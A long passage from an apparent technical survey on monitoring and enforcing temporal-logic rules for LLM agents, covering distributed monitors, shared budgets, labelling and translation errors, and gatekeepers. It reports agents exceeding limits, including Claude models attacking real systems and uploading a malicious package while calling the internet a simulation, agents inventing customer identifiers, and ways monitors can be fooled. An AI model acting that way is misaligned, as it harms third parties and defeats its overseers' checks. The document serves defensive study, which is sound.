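A condition of this kind can't protect a shared budget. If all ten instances add up the spending they can see and then pay at the same moment, none of them has counted the other nine payments.

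### One monitor or many

A central monitor that receives every event can check the ceiling directly. But *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) notes that a single monitor can become a bottleneck, and if it fails, nothing checks the rule. Several monitors can share the work, but each receives only part of the information and must exchange it with the others (*On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications Semantics, Properties, Analysis, and Simulation*, 2018). Babaoğlu and Marzullo add that two monitors can construct different global states of the same run, each consistent, and react in conflicting ways.

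Monitoring is hardest when monitors may crash and messages or processing steps may take any length of time, because a monitor then can't tell whether another has crashed or is just slow. Castañeda and Rodríguez (2025) prove in *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* that such monitors can decide only rules that don't depend on the real-time order of events at different processes. For example, they can't decide the rule that no instance may start a payment to a supplier after another instance has finished revoking that supplier's approval. Adding verdicts such as "maybe" or more powerful operations on shared memory doesn't help. The theorem doesn't rule out monitoring a ceiling on total spending, because reordering payments doesn't change their sum.

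Earlier results were more favourable because they assumed that the system waits for its monitors. In one that Castañeda and Rodríguez describe, every property has a number k, and k + 1 different verdicts are enough if the system doesn't change during the check. If the system moves to its next state only after the monitors have finished with the current one, 2k + 4 verdicts are enough. Agents that keep working while monitors check them meet neither condition.

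One way around the theorem is to make the system timestamp its responses and accept a weaker guarantee. The monitor is then allowed to report a violation that didn't occur in the current run, as long as it can produce an incorrect run that the system could have had. This guarantee is close to Cooper and Marzullo's "possibly".

### When reports are missing

An attacker may also stop reports from arriving. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, consider an attacker who can delay or suppress reports but can't forge them. They prove that no monitor can have all three of these properties:

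- It is *sound*, so it never clears a run that breaks the rule or reports a violation in a run that doesn't.
- It is *decisive*, so it never answers "unknown".
- It is *available*, so it answers by every deadline.

Suppose nine instances have reported payments totaling 18,000 euros, and the tenth has not reported. The tenth may have done nothing, or it may have paid 4,500 euros and an attacker may have blocked its report. The monitor has the same evidence in both cases, so any definite answer is wrong in one of them. The proof applies to every rule that a finite set of events from at least two instances can permanently violate. This includes a ceiling on total payments but not a limit on the closing balance, because later refunds can bring the balance back within the limit.

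The verdict "undecided" in earlier sections depended on future events, whereas "unknown" here depends on events that may already have happened.

To declare a run free of violations, the monitor needs evidence that no events are missing. If each instance numbers its events, the monitor can detect a gap when it receives event 7 without event 6. Numbering alone doesn't reveal the loss of an instance's last event, so each instance also regularly sends its highest event number so far. If these messages stop, the monitor marks the instance as unavailable after a timeout, which requires some assumption about how long messages take to arrive. Each verdict states the time up to which every instance is accounted for, as in "no violation up to 14:05".

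Kekatos and colleagues tested this on a simulated surveillance swarm of four platforms, with language models doing the planning. One rule limited the whole swarm's emissions. In nine incidents, monitors on the individual platforms gave nine false all-clears. A central monitor that didn't check for missing evidence gave three, and the new protocol gave none. The regular messages used 24 of the 364 bytes that each platform sent per time window. Without them, 25 of 72 verdicts were false all-clears. The swarm was small, and the experiment tested how evidence reaches the monitor but not whether the rules were right.

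Firms that start and stop instances as needed also have to report each start and stop to the monitor. Otherwise the monitor can't distinguish an instance that has shut down from one that an attacker has silenced. The protocol assumes that instances report their own events honestly. To detect a payment that an instance hides, the monitor needs an independent record, such as the bank's.

### Sharing a budget in advance

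The firm can avoid reconstructing the joint trace by dividing the money before any instance spends it. An equal split gives each instance 2,000 euros. This guarantees that total spending stays within the ceiling, but it forbids every payment of 4,500 euros, even on a day when the other nine instances spend nothing.

A central counter allows any four payments of 4,500 euros. But every payment has to wait for the counter, and if it fails, all payments stop. The counter must also check the total and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise, suppose 13,000 euros have been spent and two instances read this total at the same time. Each calculates that its payment of 4,500 would bring the total to 17,500, both pay, and the total reaches 22,000.

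*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases in which agents overran their budgets for model calls, and links 11 catalogued incidents to races of this kind between agents. In a test, agents overspent in all 30 runs when they shared a counter without a lock, but never when the counter was properly locked. *Agent libOS* similarly distinguishes a preliminary check, which holds no money back, from a reservation, which sets aside the maximum cost before the action and settles the actual cost later. Reservations can tie up a lot of money when the cost isn't known in advance. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost.

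As a compromise, the firm could give four instances transferable allowances of 4,500 euros each and keep 2,000 in reserve. An instance that needs more could ask for a transfer. As long as unspent allowances, the reserve, transfers in transit and spending add up to 20,000 euros, each instance can help keep total spending within the shared ceiling by checking only its own allowance.

| Method | When an instance can pay 4,500 euros | When it must contact others | If it loses its connection |
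|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | never | never | it can spend up to 2,000 euros |
| Central counter | while the shared total allows it | before every payment | it can't pay |
| Transferable allowances | while its own allowance is large enough | when its allowance runs out | it can spend its own allowance |

Database designers call this technique *escrow*. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) uses it to give each copy of a database its own spending rights. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) applies it to a health system's budget, where purchases need no coordination until the local share runs out. Escrow can still block a payment that the total remaining budget would cover. If each of the four instances pays 3,000 euros, 8,000 euros remain, but no instance can pay 4,500 until they combine their allowances.

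Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, prove that when instances lose contact with each other, each can safely keep spending only the money allocated exclusively to it beforehand. If two disconnected instances could both spend the same 4,500 euros, neither could tell whether the other had already spent it.

The firm might *lease* allowances, so that they expire and a crashed instance doesn't hold money forever. Zhu and Wang show how this can lead to overspending. In their example, two workers are allowed one paid request each. Worker B makes its request, and worker A sends one too, but the reply to A gets lost, so the controller treats A as failed and takes back its allowance. B then spends that allowance on a second request, and A's original request still goes through, so the workers make three paid requests on a budget of two.

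A payment may therefore have gone through even if its lease has expired. Zhu and Wang's protocol keeps the money reserved until an authenticated record shows whether the payment went through. If no record arrives, the firm can write the money off but can't spend it again. The guarantee holds only if every payment passes through a gateway that verifies the reservation first.

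## From logged events to the terms of a formula

A gatekeeper can guarantee that every run it lets through satisfies G(pay → O approve). What the firm actually wants is that no money leaves its account without a manager's approval. To get from the guarantee to that conclusion, it needs three more premises:

1. The log contains an event for every payment and every approval.
2. The labelling function makes `pay` true at exactly the payments and `approve` true at exactly the approvals.
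3. The formula is true of exactly the runs that follow the firm's rule.

A proof about the formula does not establish any of these assumptions. If one is false, the proof is still correct, but money can leave the account without approval.

Some errors cost much more than others. An event missing from the log has the same effect as an event without its label.

| Error | What the gatekeeper does |
|---|---|
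| A payment lacks the label `pay` | lets that payment through unchecked |
| Another event has the label `pay` | blocks a harmless action, if there has been no approval yet |
| An approval lacks the label `approve` | blocks approved payments until it recognizes another approval |
| Another event has the label `approve` | lets every later payment through |

The last error is the worst because "once" stays true after the first detected approval. If a labelling function wrongly detects an approval at 1 per cent of events, and its errors are independent, it has a 63 per cent chance of disabling the rule within 100 events. Under the stricter rule that each payment needs its own approval, a false approval lets through only one payment.

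### Facts missing from the log

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested what existing logs can support by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly, the monitor for first-order temporal rules. One collection, from the AgentDojo benchmark, has both ordinary and attacked runs. Another, STAC, has 483 chains of ordinary-looking tool calls, each ending in a harmful call.

The researchers wrote five general rules, one for each kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off protection, moving money, sending data out, and operating or reconfiguring a device. Each rule requires the action to have been approved earlier, as in G ∀a. (destructive(a) → O approved(a)). The AgentDojo figures below are for agents running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

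| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|
| Harmful chains in STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless runs in AgentDojo | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

These results provide little evidence about temporal logic, because the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals. The condition "once approved" was therefore always false, and each rule amounted to a ban on one kind of action. A list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work also involves moving money, the rules flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of harmless runs.

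Only six STAC chains contain an approval event. Neither collection has timestamps, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test time limits. MonPoly agreed with two other monitors, but this doesn't make up for the missing facts, because all three received the same incomplete events.

A more precise rule, using information the logs did contain, flagged a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in earlier account data. Compared with the general rule about moving money, it reduced alarms on harmless banking runs from 44 to 24 per cent, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. History can't be trusted as evidence if an outsider can write to it, so the log also needs to include the source of its information.

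The researchers propose recording twelve fields for every event. The table matches them with rules from earlier sections.

| Fields | Rules that need them |
|---|---|
| tool, action | bans on a kind of action |
| object, recipient | approval for a particular file or supplier |
| approval ID | a separate approval for each payment |
| timestamp | deadlines, cooling-off periods and rate limits |
| session ID | limits that span several sessions |
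| actor | limits that several instances share |
| state before, state after | rules about balances, or about whether a backup still exists |
| source, trust domain | rules about where information came from |

The list has no separate field for amounts, so to enforce its daily limit, the firm would have to record the amount as part of the action.

A field for approvals is useless if nobody can approve anything. AgentDojo gives the agent one user message at the start of each run, so the user can't respond to a proposed action. The researchers also examined τ-bench, a collection of airline and retail conversations in which the agent must ask before it changes anything. In 1,039 of its 1,980 runs, or 52.5 per cent, the user gave permission before such a change. Users gave these permissions in conversation, not through tool calls, so a labelling function would have to interpret what they wrote.

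### Wrong labels

The simplest labelling functions look for words in tool names. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* used this method, and its first version treated "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval, which matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. That version also counted some read-only calls as approvals or financial actions. Correcting these errors raised detection of successful AgentDojo attacks from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent and lowered alarms on harmless runs from 31.7 to 29.3 per cent. False approvals may have been hiding attacks, which would explain the rise in detection.

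A rule also cannot detect harmful text from tool names alone. In a third collection, R-Judge, the same rules flagged only 71 of 301 unsafe records, along with 44 of 270 safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved problems such as leaked private information or dangerous advice.

Language models can label events by their meaning. Alamdari and colleagues measured the accuracy of six models at this task in three simulated environments.

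| Environment | Least accurate model | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Truck deliveries | 77% | 79% |
| Cooking game | 87% | 99% |
| Science experiments | 98% | 99% |

Labels of this quality were enough for small models with progression to match or beat frontier judges. To find out why the judges struggled, the researchers gave models artificial traces with events such as "a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". These events are trivial to label, so only the temporal reasoning is hard. The researchers varied the distance between relevant events from 1 to 1,000 steps and the number of rules from 1 to 20.

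For the simple rule "A happens, and later B", smaller models became less accurate once A and B were about ten steps apart and did little better than chance at longer distances, while frontier models remained accurate. On a rule with 16 alternative sequences of events, frontier models also became less accurate as the distance or the number of rules grew. Progression doesn't have this weakness if the labels are correct.

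The comparison in the three environments has two limitations. Its strongest judges were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. The researchers also determined the correct verdicts by applying the same formulas to perfect labels, so the experiment couldn't reveal whether a formula misstated its rule.

The soundness theorem holds only if every label is correct. If each label has a 98 per cent chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that 50 labels are all correct is only 36 per cent. Many labelling errors won't affect the verdict, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the verdict is correct.

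A single wrong label can also leave a rule marked "violated" permanently. The experiments therefore used a version of the monitor that restarts the formula after every "violated" or "satisfied" verdict. Restarting can change what a rule means. Under ¬pay W approve, an approval satisfies the formula, which then restarts. If the agent then makes the approved payment, the monitor reports a violation because the restarted formula has no record of the approval.

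Alamdari and colleagues also built a monitor that tries to prevent violations. It samples possible continuations to estimate the risk of a violation within the next three steps. If the risk is too high, it intervenes in one of three ways:

- It samples five actions and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds a plain-language version of the remaining formula to the agent's prompt.
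- It hands the step to a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

In every combination of model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. The researchers chose agents that broke the rules fairly often, and they counted violations with perfect labels, which a firm wouldn't have.

Labels can be badly wrong if the labelling function relies on the agent's own account. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly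 described the internet as a simulation.

Suppose the rule for the exercise had been G(attack → simulated), or "attack only simulated systems". A labelling function that relied on either the model's reasoning or the instructions would have made `simulated` true, and the run would have satisfied the formula. Anthropic saw a similar problem when it tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed this incident because, based on that reasoning, they classified the environment as simulated.

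Anthropic also showed the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time and without context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79 per cent of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized signs of the real internet in its reasoning at only three points, about 1 per cent of its actions. The gap shows how strongly context affected the model's reading of the same evidence, although the 79 per cent isn't an accuracy rate, because part of the environment was simulated.

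A labelling function sometimes needs context. "Yes, go ahead" is an approval only in response to a proposal, so the function's input must include what the agent proposed. It doesn't need to include the agent's reasoning about whether the user has agreed. For an atom such as `simulated`, network records are a better source than the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's later search for similar incidents began with a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged.

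Even a correct label for `simulated` would not have covered every mistake in these incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. A rule for that incident would need an atom such as `authorized`, with evidence from whoever can give permission.

### Formulas that misstate the rule

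Most people will write their rules in ordinary language and have a specialist or a language model translate them. Dantas and colleagues call this translation the bottleneck, citing a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of model translations had the right meaning. The lower figure is GPT-4o's result in *Planetarium* (2024), where 94.4 per cent of its translations looked valid. GPT-4o is an old model, and the test used a different kind of language, PDDL, which describes planning problems.

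Results for LTL vary widely. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translation system that produced valid syntax in 93.7 per cent of cases but the right meaning in only 27.8 per cent. The system also checked whether each formula was satisfiable and non-trivial. Since 86.2 per cent of its outputs passed every check, at least 58 per cent of all outputs passed but had the wrong meaning. Older general-purpose models got the meaning right less often, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaching 15.4 per cent when given five examples.

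*LTLGuard* (2026) raised the accuracy of a 12-billion-parameter model from 31.4 to 67.1 per cent by restricting it to valid syntax and retrieving relevant examples. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), recent models reached perfect or nearly perfect scores on most requirements after seeing a few examples. They did best when a requirement had a clear trigger, response and time span.

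The difficulty of the formula explains part of this variation. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that models were less accurate when the formula was larger, had more deeply nested temporal operators or needed a larger automaton. The length of the English sentence predicted accuracy less consistently, so a short sentence about a long pattern of behaviour can be hard to translate.

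*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* reports two persistent errors. For one requirement, models often reversed the "if" and "then" parts. Under another requirement, only the person who started a call could talk, and everyone else could only listen. Models often covered either the speaker or the listeners but not both.

A human reviewer may not catch such errors. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked students and researchers to translate between English and LTL.

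| Participants | Errors when reading formulas | Errors when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing was to leave out a G. In reading, many students took "until" to mean "weak until".

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "the blue light turns on exactly once". If the firm wants the agent to pay an invoice exactly once, the corresponding formula is ¬pay U (pay ∧ N G ¬pay), where N is weak next. Writing F(pay ∧ N G ¬pay) instead is an easy mistake. That formula requires only that some payment is the last one, so every finite run with at least one payment satisfies it, including one in which the agent pays the invoice five times.

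Expertise doesn't reliably solve the problem. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) asked people to judge whether formal specifications made a system behave as intended. It concluded that temporal logic is not inherently easy for people to interpret and that experts overestimate how easy it is.

Greenman and colleagues suggest that some readers might have avoided their mistakes if the survey had also asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. The firm can check each rule against short traces of both kinds before using it. The table tests four versions of "no payment before an approval", with wrong verdicts in bold.

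| Formula | approval, payment | payment | mail, payment | mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(pay → O approve) | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| pay → O approve (no G) | passes | fails | **passes** | passes |
| G(O approve → pay) (reversed) | **fails** | **passes** | **passes** | passes |
| ¬pay U approve ("until" instead of "weak until") | passes | fails | fails | **fails** |

The test finds an error only if someone thinks of a trace that exposes it. Without "mail, payment", for example, no one would notice the missing G. The events in these traces are already labelled correctly, so the traces test only the formula. To test the labels too, the firm can run the monitor on raw records, such as an email thread and the matching bank statement, and compare its verdicts with those of a person who has read the original rule but not the formula.

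## What enforcement does to an agent's work

An office agent that does nothing all day breaks none of the firm's spending or approval rules, but it also pays no invoices. To find out whether enforcement produces an agent that is both safe and useful, researchers need three separate measures:

- *Conformance* is the share of runs that follow the rules.
- *Task success* is the share of tasks the agent completes correctly, whether or not it breaks a rule along the way.
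- The *safe success rate* is the share of tasks the agent completes correctly without breaking any rule.

Papers use the word "utility" for either of the last two. Suppose the agent attempts 100 tasks without a gatekeeper:

| | Followed the rules | Broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 50 | 20 |
| Failed the task | 25 | 5 |

Conformance is 75 per cent, task success is 70 per cent and safe success is 50 per cent. The firm then adds a gatekeeper that blocks every violation and nothing else, so conformance rises to 100 per cent. If the agent gives up after every block, task success falls to 50 per cent and safe success stays at 50 per cent. Safe success rises only if the agent finds a permitted way to finish some of the 25 tasks in which it would have broken a rule. Safe success can fall if the gatekeeper also blocks permitted actions.

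### Checking each call with a solver

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, from December 2025, describes Agent-C, a system with five rule templates. P and Q stand for tools, and φ and ψ for conditions on the calls:

- Before(P, φ, Q, ψ): every call to P that satisfies φ has an earlier call to Q that satisfies ψ.
- After(P, φ, Q, ψ): every such call to P has a later call to Q that satisfies ψ.
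- Seq(P, φ, Q, ψ): the run contains such a call to P, followed by such a call to Q.
- Forall(P, φ): every call to P satisfies φ.
- Exists(P, φ): some call to P satisfies φ.

Conditions can also refer to earlier tool results and the current contents of a database. For example, a Before rule in an online shop requires the agent to look up the customer before it opens an order, and the order must belong to that customer.

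When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C adds the call to the trace. It then uses Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, to determine whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules together. Agent-C allows the call only if Z3 finds that one exists, so it also rejects the call if Z3 runs out of time. Because Z3 receives all the rules at once, it can detect conflicts that simple formula progression misses, such as a freeze on payments while the agent still has an invoice to pay.

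After Agent-C rejects a call, it tries to get a different one from the model. It can discard only the rejected call and sample a new one if the model has open weights, but it has to send the whole prompt again if the model is behind a commercial interface. In shop tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, resampling only the call gave a safe success rate of 42.1 per cent, while resending the prompt gave 36.5 per cent.

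On τ-bench, average conformance rose from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. These averages include 34 adversarial tasks, in which the user tries to make the agent break a rule. Utility, which here means safe success, rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. The results for ordinary tasks alone are below, in per cent.

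| Model and domain | Conformance without Agent-C | Safe success without Agent-C | Safe success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 23.5 | 11.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 34.7 | 12.0 | 39.3 |

When weighted by the number of tasks, these results are lower than the paper's averages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises from 66.1 to 69.3 per cent and GPT-5 from 61.0 to 64.3 per cent, a gain of about three percentage points each.

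The small model gained most because it had broken the rules so often. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on airline tasks, conformance rose by 30 points but safe success by only 1.5, and more than half of the runs followed every rule and still failed the task. The paper doesn't report how often agents completed tasks regardless of whether they followed the rules, so they may have completed fewer overall even where safe success rose.

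Conformance is 100 per cent by construction. Agent-C never carries out a call that breaks a rule, so this result confirms that the program works but says nothing about the models. (The proof covers only runs that end normally. If the agent stops while an After rule is still open, the run ends in an error state.)

The figure also measures conformance only to the rules as written. To enforce τ-bench's requirement that the user confirm certain changes, Agent-C checks for an earlier call to a tool named `action_confirmed`. The agent makes that call itself, so it would still conform if it called the tool without asking the user.

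### What happens after a block

ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues published in September 2026, expresses rules as *contracts*, each pairing an assumption about the agent's environment with a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. For instance, a contract can guarantee that the agent pays only approved invoices, assuming the approval service provides valid answers. If the service fails, the result doesn't count as a violation by the agent. When ContrAgent blocks a call, it sends the agent the contract that applies and, where possible, what to do first. At the end of a session, it lists any duties the agent hasn't performed.

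Xiao and colleagues tested this on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. "Success" below is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action did not go through.

| Method | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
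| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Rules in the prompt made the agent refuse too much. As the number of rules per task grew, its success on permitted tasks fell from 87 to 18 per cent, while success with ContrAgent stayed at 77 per cent or above. ContrAgent's largest loss was in healthcare, where success fell from 90 to 83 per cent because the agent didn't try again after a block, although it could have. These results are close to a best case, since the contracts came from the same written procedures that determine which tasks are permitted.

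*AgentLTL* (July 2026) compares two responses to a violation. Its gatekeeper, like ContrAgent, blocks only calls that would permanently break a rule. Under "block and warn", the gatekeeper blocks the call and warns the agent, but lets the same call through if the agent repeats it. Under the stricter setting, the system ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The tasks are synthetic procedures with 2 to 50 required tool calls. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies, so a run can score 0.9 despite a violation.

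Block-and-warn improved compliance in five of seven models, with the largest gain in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 0.596 to 0.867. Two Qwen models that already scored well without enforcement got slightly worse. Forced termination scored lower than both block-and-warn and no enforcement for three models (four according to the paper's text, but three in its table), although it scored highest for Qwen3.5-397B. The lower scores are partly due to the scoring method, which counts required calls left undone when a run stops early as violations. Stopping mid-transaction can also do real harm, for example after the agent has cancelled an old order but before it has placed the new one.

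A developer can also use the compliance score in training, so that the agent proposes fewer bad calls. *AgentLTL* reports an experiment with Qwen3-4B in which half of the reward was for compliance and the rest was for correct answers and similarity to a reference trace. On two kinds of procedure that the researchers kept out of training, accuracy rose from 7.7 to 46.2 per cent and compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. Because the reward was mixed, it is impossible to tell how much of these changes came from the compliance score. The trained model still breaks rules, so it doesn't replace a gatekeeper.

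Blocking can even raise an agent's task success rate. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, including a cancellation that the policy forbids. The task then fails because the final database is wrong, but no error message appears. For GPT-4o-mini, 78 per cent of failures were silent in this way. Four simple checks on proposed calls raised its success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent in a single, smaller experiment.

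Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's gain came from the check on cancellations, which was right in all 161 of its blocks. The check on baggage was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. In the retail domain, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls, extra checks brought no gain. In one airline task, the agent repeatedly triggered the same block and failed all five attempts.

### The verifier tax

A March 2026 study seems to contradict these results. According to Dantas and colleagues, a system in the study blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this gap the "verifier tax". They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low, partly because nobody has replicated the study.

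The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), tested two open-weights models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench, with and without a verifier that checked each proposed action against the policy. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt.

| Model and domain | Task success without verifier | Task success with verifier | Safe success without verifier | Safe success with verifier |
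|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already close to zero without the verifier, and the verifier didn't lower it in any of the four settings. The study therefore doesn't show that enforcement reduces safe success, although Dantas and colleagues describe its finding that way. Sah and colleagues use the term "verifier tax" for the increase in token use, which was 2.0 to 2.8 times as high with a verifier.

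The 94 per cent figure comes from one setting, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, where most violations involved invented identifiers. In one run without the verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The verifier was instructed to approve every customer search, so it would have allowed this call. The 94 per cent figure probably leaves out such calls, because otherwise it is hard to explain why nearly all successful runs still contained a violation. The verifier also had to accept the agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row, but this happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs.

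Agents rarely recovered after a block, as Sah and colleagues emphasize, but they also rarely succeeded without one. Among runs with no tool errors, 18.7 per cent of those with at least one rejection succeeded, compared with 21.3 per cent of those with none.

### Why the two studies differ

Agent-C achieved far higher safe success on the same benchmark. Its best results came from much stronger models, but model strength can't fully explain the difference. Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than either of Sah and colleagues' models, reached 42.1 per cent on retail tasks with Agent-C and 11.3 per cent without it.

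The enforcement differed too. Agent-C uses a solver that takes the database into account, and if it can't find a permitted call, it returns an error without acting. Sah and colleagues used a small language model to detect violations and generate explanations of them for another copy of the same model. The studies also used different models to play the simulated customers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Agent-C experiments and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in the other study.

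The two studies also counted different things as violations. Agent-C's conformance is measured against the rules it enforces, and its rule for opening an order accepts any email address that leads to the order's owner, even if the agent guessed it. Sah and colleagues used a separate audit that counts an invented identifier as a violation. Nobody has run either system with the other's models and rules, so we don't know how much each difference contributes.

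The choice of rules can greatly change an agent's safe success rate. Xiao and colleagues scored recorded τ²-bench runs against 37 policy rules. Judged by the final database alone, Claude 3.7 succeeded on all four attempts at 25 to 60 per cent of tasks, depending on the domain. When any violation counted as a failure, the figure was zero in every domain. But in 97 to 99 per cent of its successful runs, the agent had combined a message to the user with a tool call, which broke a procedural rule but may have harmed nobody. A firm that sees a safe success rate of zero therefore needs to know which rules the agent broke.

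To catch invented identifiers, Sah and colleagues propose checking that every identifier in a call has appeared in an earlier tool result, but they did not test this. In first-order temporal logic, the rule is G ∀x. (use(x) → O supplied(x)), which has the same form as the rule that the agent may pay only approved suppliers. A gatekeeper can enforce it, but `supplied` must also cover what the user has typed, or the agent couldn't look up a customer by the email address the customer has just given.

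## Which cumulative harms can be stated and which cannot

A gatekeeper can enforce only a rule that someone has written down. The table below lists harms from the earlier sections, plus unequal treatment, and gives the weakest language covered so far that can express a rule against each one. The last column assumes a complete log and correct labels.

| Harm | Weakest language | What someone must observe | Can one run show the violation? |
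|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order: a payment before any approval | LTL | payments and approvals, in order | yes |
| Missed deadline: no confirmation within 24 hours | MTL | timestamps, and a clock that keeps ticking | yes, once the deadline has passed |
| Excessive rate: four payments in 60 minutes | TPTL, or MTL with counting | the time of every payment | yes |
| Exceeded total: over 20,000 euros in a day | STL over a running total, or MFOTL with sums | every amount | yes |
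| Unapproved object: a payment to a supplier nobody approved | first-order temporal logic | the supplier in each payment and approval | yes |
| Joint overspending by ten instances | the same as for a single agent's total | every instance's payments | yes, but only the joint run |
| Hidden dependence on a secret | HyperLTL with two traces | runs that differ only in the secret | no, it takes two |
| Unequal treatment of two applicants | HyperLTL with two traces | runs that differ only in the protected trait | no, it takes two |
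| Slow disclosure: a deterministic agent's capacity exceeds ten bits | HyperLTL with 1,025 traces | the different outputs possible for the same public inputs | no, it takes 1,025 |
| Unequal acceptance rates | a probabilistic logic | many decisions, with each applicant's group | no, runs give only statistical evidence |
| Loss of the ability to undo | branching-time logic | the options open at each step | no, and no finite set of runs can |

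"Weakest" depends on which atoms are available. If the firm already has an atom for "today's total exceeds 20,000 euros", plain LTL is enough for the fourth row. Slow disclosure and loss of undo also have stricter substitutes that a single run can violate. The substitute for slow disclosure is a cap on the number of possible replies (in the section on leakage), and the one for loss of undo is the rule that a backup must always exist (in the section on hyperproperties).

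### Two rules against unequal treatment

Suppose the office agent also sorts job applications, one per run, and decides whom to invite to an interview. The firm doesn't want a protected trait, such as ethnicity, to affect the decision. Let `application` stand for everything the applicant submits apart from the trait. The rule is

∀π. ∀π′. (decision_π = decision_π′) W (application_π ≠ application_π′).

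Two applicants each have an accounting certificate and three years' experience. The agent invites the one from group A and rejects the one from group B. Neither decision breaks the rule by itself, because an agent could comply by inviting all such applicants or by rejecting them all. But the two runs together violate it whatever else the agent does, so the rule is a 2-safety property.

Teuber and Beckert (2023) point out in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* that this is noninterference with the trait in place of the secret, so tools that search programs for leaks can also search them for unequal treatment. They ran one on the German government's published program for wage tax. The program takes a person's religion as input because it also computes church tax, and the tool proved that religion has no effect on the wage tax. *CertiFair* (2022) applies self-composition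 to neural networks, so that a verifier can search for a pair of applicants whom a network treats differently. To test a language-model agent, the firm can copy a real application, change the trait and run the agent again.

*Demographic parity* is a rule about rates. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) defines it as a limit ε on the difference between two groups' chances of a good outcome, which here gives

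|P(invite | group A) − P(invite | group B)| ≤ ε.

The table compares two policies, the second adapted from an example by Teuber and Beckert. Each pair of percentages gives the invitation rates for groups A and B.

| Policy | Treats matching applicants alike | Half of each group has a certificate | 80% of A and 40% of B have one |
|---|---|---|---|
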